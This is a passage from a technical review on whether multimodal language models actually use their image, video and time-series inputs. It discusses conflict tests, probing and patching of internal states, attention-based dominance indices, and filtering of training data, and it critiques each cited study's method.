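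After Time-MQA's specialised training, which used text answers, the share of correct new answers rose from 17% to 44% across all the cases where the answer changed. This goes against the idea that text-only supervision always teaches a model to ignore its input, although nearly all the improvement came from flat lines and zeros. For series taken from another question, the share rose only from 28% to 30%.

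### Numbers against words

A conflict test can also pair a time series with a written description that contradicts it. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) generated 16 readings of a risk score, one per minute, and asked models whether the next reading would be above 0.5. The prompt also contained a summary, without figures, of a different series that pointed to the opposite answer. They ran 2,000 prompts per setting on seven openly available models, all of which were very accurate when given only the correct source.

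The Qwen3 models mostly followed the numbers, and some larger ones scored below 50% when the text was right. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B followed the text more often. They were also slightly less accurate with the numbers alone, so being worse at reading the numbers may partly explain that preference. Most models gave more weight to whichever source came last.

Nothing in these prompts indicated which source was right, so the results measure a preference, not an error. Another setting gave a clue by making one source more recent. In one prompt, the readings ended at 14:09 with a value of 0.96, a summary of 14:26 to 14:33 described the risk as low, and the question was about 14:34. Models followed the newer source fairly consistently.

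The models did worse when the clue was that one source was unreliable, but some of those prompts are questionable tests. In one, four of the eight readings were missing and the other four fell from 0.36 to 0.16, while the summary called the risk high. The benchmark counts "high" as correct, although trusting the four remaining readings seems reasonable.

Adding a false forecast from an external tool caused the largest failures. Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero when the forecast came after the observations in the prompt. Every forecast in this setting was wrong, unlike those of a useful tool, so the result again shows what the models rely on by default. All the series were written as text, so a model with a series encoder might behave differently.

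Dates can conflict with a series too. *Put the World Back* (2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash on questions about matching news events to points in a series. Accuracy fell from 52% with the correct dates to 32% with shuffled dates, so the model was using the dates, but it detected the mismatch in only about a third of its runs.

### Other reasons for a wrong number

A wrong number can have several causes besides neglect of the series. Simple changes to the input help to tell them apart:

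| Cause | Possible error on the series with the spike | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | "Rises steadily", whatever the series | Reverse the series |
| Coarse patches | Misses the spike | Widen the spike to several points |
| Lost positions | Finds 41 but places it eighth | Ask for the value at a given position |
| Normalisation | Right shape, wrong level | Multiply every value by ten |
| Weak arithmetic | Reads 20 and 41 correctly but gives a range of 31 | Supply both numbers and ask for the difference |

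In patches of four, the spike shares a token with 24, 26 and 27, and the encoder may keep little more than their general level. This is probably why TimeSense became much worse at locating change points with longer patches. But smaller patches were not always better. Zhang and colleagues measured 39% accuracy at describing complex series with patches of eight and 11% with patches of four.

A patch can also preserve a value but lose its position. The caption that put a 2017 peak in 2018 may be an example. Such errors also occur when the model receives the series as text. TimeOmni-1, which does, placed a maximum of 3.2724 at position 72, where the value was 0.2344. The maximum was at position 100.

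Normalisation rescales a series so that one encoder can handle both microvolts and millions of dollars. Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting LLMs for General Time Series Understanding and Prediction*, subtract the mean $\mu$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \frac{41-25.8}{5.2}\approx 2.9.$$

After rescaling, a peak of 41 and a peak of 410 in a series ten times as large would both become 2.9, so a model that received only the rescaled values could not tell a normal heart rate from a dangerous one. Parker and colleagues therefore give the model the scale separately. ChatTS includes the normalisation figures in its prompt, so its errors are unlikely to come from a complete loss of scale.

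A model can read everything correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. TimeOmni-1 calculated the ranges of two series as 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader weakness in operations that combine several parts of a series, such as counting events or comparing days. ChatTS-14B scored 0.72 on questions about patterns at different time scales but only 0.29 on questions that required combining parts, where guessing scored 0.26. An agent with statistical tools scored 0.79 on both. The tools may not explain the whole difference, because the agent used GPT-5.4, a different model that had also helped to write the questions. GPT-4o scored 0.76 on the combining questions without tools.

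## Finding out whether the signal is lost or left unread

When a model misses the fifth leg on a dog, the vision encoder may have failed to capture it, or the language model may have lost it while processing the image tokens. The information may also have survived without affecting the answer. Anyone with access to the model's internal states can look for the point of failure by probing and patching.

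### Probing stage by stage

To look for leg counts, a researcher runs the frozen model on pictures with known counts, records the state $h$ at one point in the network, and fits a probe such as

$$P(\text{count}=c\mid h)=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)_c.$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $W$ and bias $b$. The probe's accuracy on new pictures measures how much a linear readout can extract at that point in the model. The researcher repeats this at the encoder output, after the projector and after each layer of the language model, then compares the probes' accuracy with that of the model's own answers.

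Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, did this for several models, averaging the features at each stage into one vector per image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Encoder | Projector | Language model output | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Bird species and dog breeds | 92% | 88% | 30% | 27% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93% | 94% | 81% | 81% |

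The encoder distinguishes the breeds, so replacing it would probably not help much. Enlarging LLaVA-NeXT's language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31% to 49%, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. The comparison favours the probe, however, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same breeds, while the model received only a question.

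Probes also need controls, because a probe can learn a task from its own training labels. Chandhok and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels, which a probe should not be able to predict from the states. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) compares probes with prompted answers and also examines untrained models. An untrained network can preserve a series in recognisable form, so a probe that succeeds on one shows only that the input contained the information.

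### Replacing internal states

Patching tests whether the model uses the information a probe can find. The researcher runs the model on two inputs with different correct answers, copies an internal state from the first run into the second, and then runs the remaining layers. If the second run's answer moves towards the first input's answer, it depends on the copied state.

Zhou and colleagues combined the two methods on the altered animals that Vo and colleagues had created. They probed the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the start of its answer from that position, and considered only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly gave the usual count, a probe on at least one of these intermediate layers gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 62.5%.

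They then took 197 pairs, such as a two-legged ostrich and the same ostrich with three legs. They copied the state of the last prompt token from the edited picture's run into the ordinary one, one layer at a time, and measured the change in

$$t=\text{logit}(\text{edited count})-\text{logit}(\text{usual count}),$$

where a logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Copying the state in early and middle layers had little effect. The change was 0.067 just before layer 27, 0.227 after that layer's attention step, and 0.301 at the output.

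Copying the final state reproduces the edited run's output exactly, so 0.301 is the edit's full effect. The edit multiplies the odds of "three" against "two" by only $e^{0.301}\approx1.35$. The extra leg therefore barely affected the output, although a probe could often detect it.

The weak effect of earlier patches is harder to interpret. After a patch to the last prompt token, later layers still read image tokens from the ordinary picture, which could restore the original answer. Patching the image tokens as well would test this.

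*DVTR-KD* (2026) presents a simpler way to find which layers use the image. It sets the vectors $v_j$ of the image tokens to zero in one layer's attention step and measures how much the loss on correct answers rises. This removes the image's direct contribution to that layer without changing the attention weights. A large rise shows that the layer matters, but a small rise may only mean that another layer supplies the same information.

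### Readable at every layer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues made the best-known case for unread information in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025). They studied models that connect a frozen vision encoder to the language model Vicuna, so the encoder was the same whether tested alone or as part of the model. Most of their tasks required matching visual details, such as deciding which of four marked points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. To test the encoder alone, they compared its features at the marked points and picked the most similar. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's features.

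With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the results were:

| Task | Chance | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Same part on two different objects | 25% | 54% | 23% | 30% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Which picture matches an art style | 50% | 68% | 53% | 45% |

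The same readouts mostly kept working on the image tokens after the projector and throughout the language model. In the last layer, though, readouts from DINOv2's tokens performed much worse for art style and for matching parts by function. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, on 5,000 examples per task and with equal numbers of adjustable parameters. Tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks, while adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped little. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the language model's use of visual information.

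The direct readout has an advantage over the model because the researchers give it the locations of the marked points. The model has to find the dots, connect them to the letters and compare the right patches. The encoder processes each picture separately, so only the language model can make that comparison. This alone could explain why tuning the language model worked best on the matching tasks. The features are good enough to solve the task once someone supplies the locations and a rule for comparing them, but the model may never have computed the answer.

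Fu and colleagues also found that the models chose each option about as often with a blank picture as with the real ones, and suggest that the models don't use the images. Similar totals for each option don't establish this, because the models may still have answered individual questions differently with the real pictures.

### Degraded in the middle layers

Wang and colleagues, in their work on predictive regularisation, found that visual information becomes harder to read inside the language model. They averaged the $N$ image tokens at each layer $l$,

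$$\bar h^{\,l}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^{\,l},$$

and trained linear probes on the result to recognise bird species and common objects. Across several models, accuracy was clearly lower in the middle layers than at the input to the language model.

The patches also became less distinct. Wang and colleagues measured how similar patches were to others from the same object and to those from different objects. Both similarities rose in the middle layers, but similarity between patches from different objects rose faster, so the boundaries between objects blurred.

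Wang and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved during training. Probe accuracy fell as accuracy rose on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. They call this a visual sacrifice, in which training on text improves the answers but loses visual detail.

The checkpoints show that a probe score can fall while answers improve, so a falling score alone is not a sign that the model uses images less. The information may also have changed form. In the middle layers, the averaged states varied along more independent directions, which Wang and colleagues interpret as higher capacity. But some of the lost detail probably mattered, since a training loss that preserves the original image tokens slightly improved most of their benchmark scores.

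### Preserved but used late

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the image tokens. They asked the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B how many objects were in a photograph, and copied the image tokens' states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the same run. The output hardly changed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.20 from the original, whereas doing the same with the text tokens gave a divergence of 34.23. They conclude that the image tokens stay much the same throughout the model, and that the model processes the text first and retrieves the visual information late.

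The comparison between image and text is uneven. The model computes its answer from the last position, which is one of the text tokens, so overwriting those tokens discards nearly all the work of the intermediate layers. The final states of the image tokens do not feed into the answer, and at most three layers could use the replaced image states.

A small effect could mean that the early and late image states are interchangeable, or that the last layers hardly read them. The second explanation fits another finding by Wang and colleagues, who converted the image tokens' late states into words and got mostly uninformative ones, such as "in" and a full stop. They suggest that the model mutes its image tokens in the deep layers. Patching in late states from a different photograph would help distinguish the two explanations. If the output still did not change, the last layers were not reading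 the image tokens.

Two other results from Shanbhag and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that image tokens stay unchanged and the model reads them only at the end. Copying the early image states into the middle layers produced a larger divergence, 0.89. In PaliGemma2-10B, copying them into the last layers raised the correct answer's logit from 12.8 to 16.4 on 82 images. If early states work better than late ones, the layers in between must have changed the image states.

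Shanbhag and colleagues also found that image tokens were very similar from one layer to the next, but small changes add up. If the cosine similarity between consecutive states were 0.95 over ten steps, and the changes were in unrelated directions, the similarity between the first and last states would be $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$.

### Why the findings can all be true

These studies measured different things:

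| Study | What the researchers examined | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu | Mostly features at marked points | Matching points, depth, style | Mostly readable at every layer |
| Wang | Average of all image tokens | Naming birds and objects | Harder to read in the middle layers |
| Shanbhag | Effect of swapping image states | Counting objects | Late swaps change little |

Averaging can hide a detail that is still present. If an encoder divides a picture into 576 patches, a dog's fifth leg might appear in six of them, which make up about 1% of the average. Differences in the background can easily outweigh that. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) measured this by editing either the object or its background. Readouts of the whole image changed little when the object changed and a lot when the background did, while readouts from the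 relevant patches showed the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues measured blurring on individual patches, so their finding is separate evidence. But patches can become more alike and still differ enough for a comparison of marked points to work.

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the accounts are compatible, because it found two different failures in the same models. In one task, the models saw two pictures, each with four random squiggles, and had to pick the squiggle in the second that matched a marked one in the first. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, but a probe at the answer position, with access only to what the model uses to answer, scored 64%. After correcting for the model's preference for certain letters, the gap was still 21 points. The result of the comparison had therefore sometimes reached the answer position without the model reporting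 it.

A readout at the marked locations scored 100% on the squiggles, even at the encoder output. The matching squiggles were pixel-for-pixel copies, so the readout only had to detect identical inputs. This makes the apparently much larger gap less meaningful.

The other failure appeared when the model had to match parts of different objects, such as the same leg on two animals. The model scored 44% and the probe at the answer position scored 43%, so that position did not hold correct answers that the model failed to output. A readout from the image tokens scored 16 points higher than the probe. The information was therefore present in the language model but did not reach the answer position.

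Zhang also identified 32 attention heads through which tokens from the second picture take information from the first. Blocking this route lowered accuracy on the squiggles by 15 points, almost to the 25% expected from guessing. This is better evidence of where the model compares the pictures than any probe score.

### What a probe's success or failure leaves open

Zhang tested whether the model used the answer that the probe could read. Removing the directions in the internal state that the probe relied on, or amplifying them up to fourfold, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So even at the answer position, information can be easy to decode yet have no measurable effect on the output.

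*Sophon* (2026) found that probes could distinguish left from right with 80–86% accuracy at the answer position in four open models. It attributes the models' spatial errors to a failure to route this information to the answer. That is plausible, but the probe scores don't establish it, because they would look the same if the models relied on some other, less reliable signal.

A linear probe can also fail when the signal is present. Suppose a model represents the trend of a series with two numbers, each +1 or −1, which agree when the series rises and differ when it falls. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, but the product of the two numbers always identifies the trend.

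*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used probes to test whether a model's internal representations show if a video is running forwards or backwards. Probe accuracy fell from 73% at the encoder to 53% late in the language model, which the paper interprets as the language model discarding the signal. But the encoder probe received the whole sequence and the later probe only a single token, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable. The paper acknowledges that nonlinear probes could help show whether the information was lost or had changed form.

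Chandhok and colleagues may also have underestimated the encoder on spatial questions. Their probes on CLIP, a common encoder, scored 48% at telling above, below, left and right apart, and they call for better encoders. But the probes averaged over patches, which removes much of the information about where things are. In the examples they show, the full models gave more correct answers than the probes on earlier stages. If a model reliably beats a probe on its own encoder, and the wording of the question doesn't reveal the answer, the probe must have missed information that the encoder kept. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) recovers the layout of a grid with a small convolutional network, which keeps the positions of the patches instead of averaging over them.

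### Comparing states with and without the image

Probes need labelled examples. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, propose a measure that does not. They run each question with and without its image and compare the last token's state at every layer, using the cosine distance

$$d_l=1-\cos\left(z_l^{\text{image}},\,z_l^{\text{no image}}\right).$$

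They divide the questions into those whose answer changes without the image and those whose answer stays the same. In all ten models they tested, the distances for the two groups separated at some layer $l^*$, which they call the visual integration point. It was layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their score for a question, total visual integration, is the average distance from that layer to the last layer $L$:

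$$\text{TVI}=\frac{1}{L-l^*+1}\sum_{l=l^*}^{L}d_l.$$

A low score is interpreted as a sign of a strong language prior. On VLind-Bench, a set of pictures that contradict expectations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly, compared with 0.30 for the difference between the model's final outputs with and without the image.

Some of this follows from the method, because the last layers determine the answer and their states should differ more when the answer changes. The correlation on VLind-Bench is also easy to overstate, because Long and colleagues converted every item into a question whose correct answer is "yes". A model that answered "no" without the picture could become correct by changing its answer for any reason.

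A model that reads an image and finds what it expected can appear to have ignored it, both on this score and in a removal test. Conversely, an image can change the model's state a lot without improving the answer. When Long and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pay more attention to images, the score rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50% to 52%.

The measure is more useful for tracking one model on a fixed set of questions. During LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning, the score rose while the integration point stayed at about the same layer. This is compatible with the falling probe scores that Wang and colleagues report, because birds can become harder to identify from the image tokens even as the answer comes to depend more on the image.

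### Deciding where the fault lies

The following rule applies to questions that the model gets wrong and whose signal contains the answer. The probes should keep the positions of patches, and the researcher should try nonlinear ones before treating a failure as a loss:

| Pattern of results | Likely fault | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes already fail at the encoder output | Encoder or input resolution | Enlarge the detail or use another encoder |
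| Probes succeed at the encoder but fail after the projector | Projector | Retrain only the projector |
| Probes succeed at the input to the language model but fail on the image tokens in later layers | Degradation inside the language model | Copy the earlier image states into those layers and see if the answers improve |
| Probes succeed on the image tokens but fail at the answer position | Failure to read the image tokens | Patch or train the attention heads that should carry the information |
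| Probes succeed at the answer position but the answer is wrong | Failure to use what has arrived | Correct for answer preferences, then edit the state and see if the answer changes |

The same steps work for a time series. The researcher can train a probe to find the position of a spike from the encoder's tokens, then probe for that position in the layers that follow.

A drop in probe accuracy matters only if it comes before the model has finished reading the signal. Suppose that zeroing the image tokens' contribution in layers 8 to 14 makes the answers worse, but zeroing it in later layers does not. If probes on those tokens start to fail at layer 20, preserving the tokens beyond that layer is unlikely to improve the answers. If the probes start to fail at layer 6, the loss could explain the errors, and restoring the tokens' earlier states is worth trying before any retraining.

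## What attention measurements can and cannot show

Attention weights are easier to obtain than probe or patching results because the model already computes them. Researchers often add up the weights on text and on the image or time series, and treat the comparison as a measure of how much the model relies on each. This comparison depends heavily on how many tokens the image or time series takes up.

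### Two indices

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, proposed the two indices that later papers most often borrow. Let $A_T$ be the total attention that the output tokens give to the text, $A_S$ the total they give to the signal, and $N_T$ and $N_S$ the numbers of text and signal tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average signal token:

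$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/N_T}{A_S/N_S}=\frac{A_T}{A_S}\times\frac{N_S}{N_T}.$$

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

$$\text{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_S)}{N_T/(N_T+N_S)}.$$

Both equal 1 when every token gets the same attention on average, and a higher value means that text gets more than its share.

Suppose a prompt has 40 text tokens and 600 image tokens, and the image receives 60% of the attention. Each text token then gets 1% on average and each image token 0.1%, so the MDI is 10. The text makes up 6.25% of the tokens and gets 40% of the attention, so the AEI is 6.4. Both indices indicate strong text dominance, although most of the attention goes to the image.

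In the last layers, Wu and colleagues measured an MDI of 157.53 for VideoLLaMA3-7B, which takes video, and 33.10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The index was only 3.52 for ChatTS-14B and 0.20 for GraphGPT, a language model that takes graphs (networks of nodes and links). The total attention on the signal gives a very different impression. The last column follows from the definition of the MDI and is approximate:

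| Model | MDI | Attention on the signal | Signal tokens per 100 text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.10 | 54.4% | 3,950 |
| ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 7.6% | 29 |
| GraphGPT | 0.20 | 14% | 3 |

Judged by MDI, Qwen looks the most dominated by text, but it gives its non-text input by far the largest share of attention. GraphGPT looks dominated by its graphs, yet 86% of its attention goes to text. Neither measure is the correct one, but ranking models by MDI largely ranks them by how many tokens their non-text inputs take up.

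### Repeating tokens and dropping them

Wu and colleagues attribute high MDI values mainly to redundancy, since an image produces hundreds of tokens, many of which carry little information. To test this, they repeated the signal's tokens five and ten times without changing their content. With ten copies, ChatTS's MDI in the last layers rose from 3.52 to 20.70, and GraphGPT's MDI rose from 0.20 to 1.35. They conclude that the number and density of tokens strongly influence which modality dominates, and that pretraining does not fix it.

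If ten copies of a token all had the same attention score as the original, the signal's total attention would grow tenfold relative to the text's. Its average per token would stay the same relative to the text's, so the MDI would not change. If the signal's total attention stayed the same, the MDI would rise tenfold. ChatTS's MDI rose 5.9-fold, so the series' total attention grew by a factor of about $10/5.9=1.7$ relative to the text's, from 7.6% of the whole to about 12%. The rise in the MDI would suggest a large shift towards text, even though the series gained attention overall.

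The copies also added no information. The model may still have used the series less when it was repeated, but testing that requires examining its answers, for example by comparing how much they change when the series is removed from prompts with and without the copies.

Wu and colleagues then removed image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that received the most attention from the vision encoder's summary token, a vector that represents the whole image. Removing 90% of the image tokens lowered the MDI on MMMU-Pro from 15.63 to 3.46, while accuracy stayed at about 33%. The MDI fell by a factor of 4.5 while the number of image tokens fell by a factor of 10, so total attention to the image fell by more than half relative to total attention to the text. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe this as rebalancing the model's attention.

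Dropping tokens at random lowered the index almost equally, to 3.49, but reduced accuracy. The index therefore cannot distinguish removing redundant tokens from removing useful ones. An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about videos shows the same problem:

| Video tokens kept | MDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 523.83 | 61% |
| The half with the most attention | 271.68 | 64% |
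| A random half | 313.70 | 58% |

Both ways of halving the tokens cut the index by at least 40%, but accuracy rose with one and fell with the other.

Compressing image tokens does seem useful for saving computation. On 500 questions from MMBench, where LLaVA scores well above chance, accuracy was 73.4% with all the image tokens and 72.6% with a tenth of them. Many of the tokens were evidently unnecessary for these questions, and a model that reads images well would probably give such tokens little attention on average.

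### Resolution

Enlarging a picture has much the same effect as copying its tokens. The number of visual tokens grows with the square of the resolution, so any per-token measure rises, as He, Liao and colleagues point out in *Diagnosing the Curse*. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 to 896 pixels wide. The largest images have 64 times the area of the smallest, so if the total attention to the image stayed the same, the MDI would rise 64-fold. The standard indices showed extreme text dominance at high resolution, which He and colleagues consider spurious.

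Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance, an alternative measure, sorts inputs into groups with similar token counts and analyses attention within each group. It also weights layers by their connection to correct answers, because a plain average can hide the layers that matter. As resolution rose on Qwen2.5-VL, both this measure and the benefit of extra resolution levelled off.

This makes comparisons between small and large images fairer. But the measure is still based on attention, and its agreement with one model family's accuracy curve is limited evidence that it tracks how much the model uses its images.

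### High values where images matter most

Wu and colleagues compared groups of questions and found that removing the images mattered most where the index was highest. If a high index meant that the model neglected its images, removing them should have mattered least there. One interpretation is that text dominates exactly when the model needs the picture, but if the picture makes a large difference to accuracy, the model must be using it despite the high index.

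Sparse attention could explain this. Suppose the answer depends on a small sign that covers 6 of 600 image patches. The model gives each of the six 5% of its attention and the other patches almost nothing, leaving 70% for 40 text tokens. The MDI is

$$\frac{0.70/40}{0.30/600}=35,$$

yet each patch of the sign gets almost three times as much attention as the average text token. A question that depends on one small detail could therefore produce a high index because the model has found the detail.

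The finding is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues do not state how many questions each group contained, but the accuracies move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20. At that size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their indices are not causal measures.

### The image can reach the answer through the question

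Both indices count only attention from the output tokens. But if the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can also attend to the image and pass information from it to the output tokens. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this route in Qwen2.5-VL-32B by blocking attention to the image from chosen positions while leaving all earlier computations unchanged.

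When the model gave only a final answer to a counting question, blocking the answer's access to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy, but blocking the question's access to the image did. This held for both generated scenes of coloured shapes and real photographs. The answer's attention to the image, which the indices measure, was therefore unnecessary here, even though the answer depended on the image.

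When the model reasoned step by step, however, blocking its access to the image from the start of the response reduced accuracy. On the generated scenes, the loss was small if blocking began after 64 tokens, by which time the model had often written down the colours it needed. Listing every object's colour in the prompt also removed the loss, but describing the same scene without the colours did not. Attention to the image can therefore fall during a long answer because the model has already copied the evidence into text.

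Blocking attention is a more direct test than measuring it. But Osaka and colleagues warn that even if blocking does not reduce performance, this does not prove that the image was unused, since the information may have taken another route.

Researchers also examine where in the image attention falls. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a sharply focused attention map means a trustworthy answer. Across 3,090 examples from three model families, correctness had almost no correlation with how spread out the attention was (−0.012) or with the number of separate areas of focus (0.001).

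Attention still mattered to the answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 of LLaVA's layers predicted whether answers were correct with an AUC of 0.725, but a probe on a single hidden state reached 0.956. Mann and colleagues' result shows that a model can concentrate its attention on a well-defined part of the image and still answer incorrectly. It does not test the MDI directly, because they measured how attention was distributed within the image, not how it was divided between image and text.

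### Image tokens that change slowly

A high index may have causes other than redundancy. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, attribute weak attention to images to the length, or norm, of the token vectors. Most current language models update a vector $h$ at each layer by

$$h^{l+1}=h^l+F\left(\text{Norm}(h^l)\right).$$

The model rescales a token's vector before computing the update $F$, so long and short vectors receive updates of similar size, and these change the direction of a long vector much less. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens enter the language model with an average norm of 40.0, compared with 1.08 for text. An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector would turn an image token of average norm by 1.4 degrees and a text token of average norm by 43 degrees.

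Li and colleagues argue that image tokens change direction more slowly than text tokens because their norms are larger, and that this lag makes it harder for attention to match a text token with the image tokens relevant to it. As predicted, image tokens changed direction more slowly in four model families, and the difference was smaller in Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, whose image tokens have norms of about 5. In Ovis2.5, however, image tokens have a norm of 64, against 1.38 for text, yet the two change at almost the same rate, so a mismatch in norms is not enough to cause the lag. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's fixed vocabulary of visual tokens prevents it.

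Their remedy is a normalisation layer after the projector that gives image tokens the same initial norm as text tokens. They trained LLaVA-style models with and without it, using one random seed. In the best version for each language model, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 62.0% with Llama-3.2-3B and from 68.5% to 69.4% with Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's largest gain, 8 points, was on MMLU, a test without images. Better use of images cannot directly explain that gain, so the layer may also have made training less disruptive to the language model. On POPE, the object-presence test, no version gained as much as one point.

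Slow change in image tokens is not necessarily a fault, because it could preserve detail from the encoder that would otherwise degrade. Li and colleagues found that the image tokens in their modified model gradually changed more slowly again during training, and they accept that some difference in speed may be appropriate.

### Routing information between modalities

Kim, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026) argue in *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* that redirecting attention cannot help if the image tokens contain too little information. Their method, MoIR, changes the tokens before they enter the language model. It scores each channel (one component of the token vectors) and blends the lowest-scoring 10% in each modality with the same channels from the other modality, in proportions learned during training.

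The score comes from a singular value decomposition of the matrix $X$ of token vectors, but it simplifies:

$$S_d=\sum_i\sigma_i^2v_{i,d}^2=\sum_n X_{n,d}^2.$$

MoIR selects channels whose sum of squared values is small, but these channels may still be informative.

Kim and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus MoIR in 12 settings. The MDI fell in ten of them, but accuracy rose in only six of those ten and fell in the other four. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on science questions, for example, the MDI fell from 198 to 90 and accuracy fell from 73.7% to 70.5%. The MDI rose in the remaining two settings, and accuracy improved in both, once from 43% to 100%. Such a large jump suggests a very small test set, and the percentages for the video benchmark are consistent with test sets of 21 to 23 questions.

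They also replaced photographs with random noise and counted how many answers stayed the same. On questions that required the picture, the share of unchanged answers fell from 58% with ordinary fine-tuning to 25% with MoIR. They interpret this as less reliance on language. But the share also fell from 69% to 37% on questions that did not require the picture, where a noisy image should make no difference. MoIR blends image values into the text tokens, so noise in the image also corrupts the question, and the lower shares may only mean that the model became easier to disturb.

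### Amplifying attention to the image

A more direct remedy is to raise the attention weights on image tokens while the model is answering, without retraining. Several groups report that this reduces hallucinated objects. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) gives some support for the idea. It found that removing certain attention heads made hallucinated words much less likely, and that these heads favoured text tokens more strongly than other heads did. Linking particular heads to the errors is better evidence than averaging attention over the whole model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also trace models' preference for one modality to their attention patterns.

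Other measurements contradict the idea that hallucination comes from too little attention to the image. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compared the words for real and hallucinated objects in models' descriptions. In the layers where attention to the image peaked, both kinds of word attended to specific image regions to a similar degree. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises studies that amplify image attention for assuming a shortage without measuring it, and for choosing the amplification strength arbitrarily. Attention weights sum to 1, so amplifying attention to the image reduces attention to everything else, and an improvement could come from either change.

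Raising the attention weights on all image tokens also boosts irrelevant ones. *Attention to details, logits to truth* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore boosts only the image tokens most similar to the text, and reports fewer hallucinations. This should help when the text mentions the right object, but could reinforce the mistake when the text suggests the wrong one.

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which more attention to the image might not help. A picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and the model has to complete the caption "Some women are playing". The wording favours "volleyball", and more attention to the whole picture would include more attention to the men's volleyball game. The paper also examines cases in which four models kept a wrong answer that they had given without the image.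 In 64% to 93% of these cases, the model could confirm that the right object or activity was present, but only 16% to 30% of responses correctly rejected false pairings such as women playing volleyball. In cases where the image had corrected the answer, 53% to 61% of responses correctly rejected false pairings.

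## Changing the training examples

When a question predicts its answer, a model can reach a low text loss with little use of the image. Developers can keep that loss and change the training examples so that the question alone no longer predicts the answer. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues did this for VQA v2, an early dataset of questions about photographs, by pairing each question with two similar photographs that have different answers. A model that ignores the photographs can answer correctly for at most one of the two.

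Collecting such pairs takes a lot of human work. More recent methods drop some of the existing examples or reuse questions with the wrong images.

### Dropping questions that the text answers

The easiest change is to ask a model every training question without its image or video and drop the questions it answers correctly. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Watch Before You Answer*, using GPT-5-mini on Video-R1-260K, a collection of 263,071 questions about videos and images. GPT-5-mini answered 31% of them correctly from the text alone. In one question, about where someone was pouring cooking oil, the wok was the only sensible option.

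They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710 questions with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers to each question and training reinforces the better ones. The reward, like the text loss, scores only the text output. Average accuracy on three video benchmarks was as follows:

| Frames per video | Before training | Trained on all questions | Trained on filtered questions |
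|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

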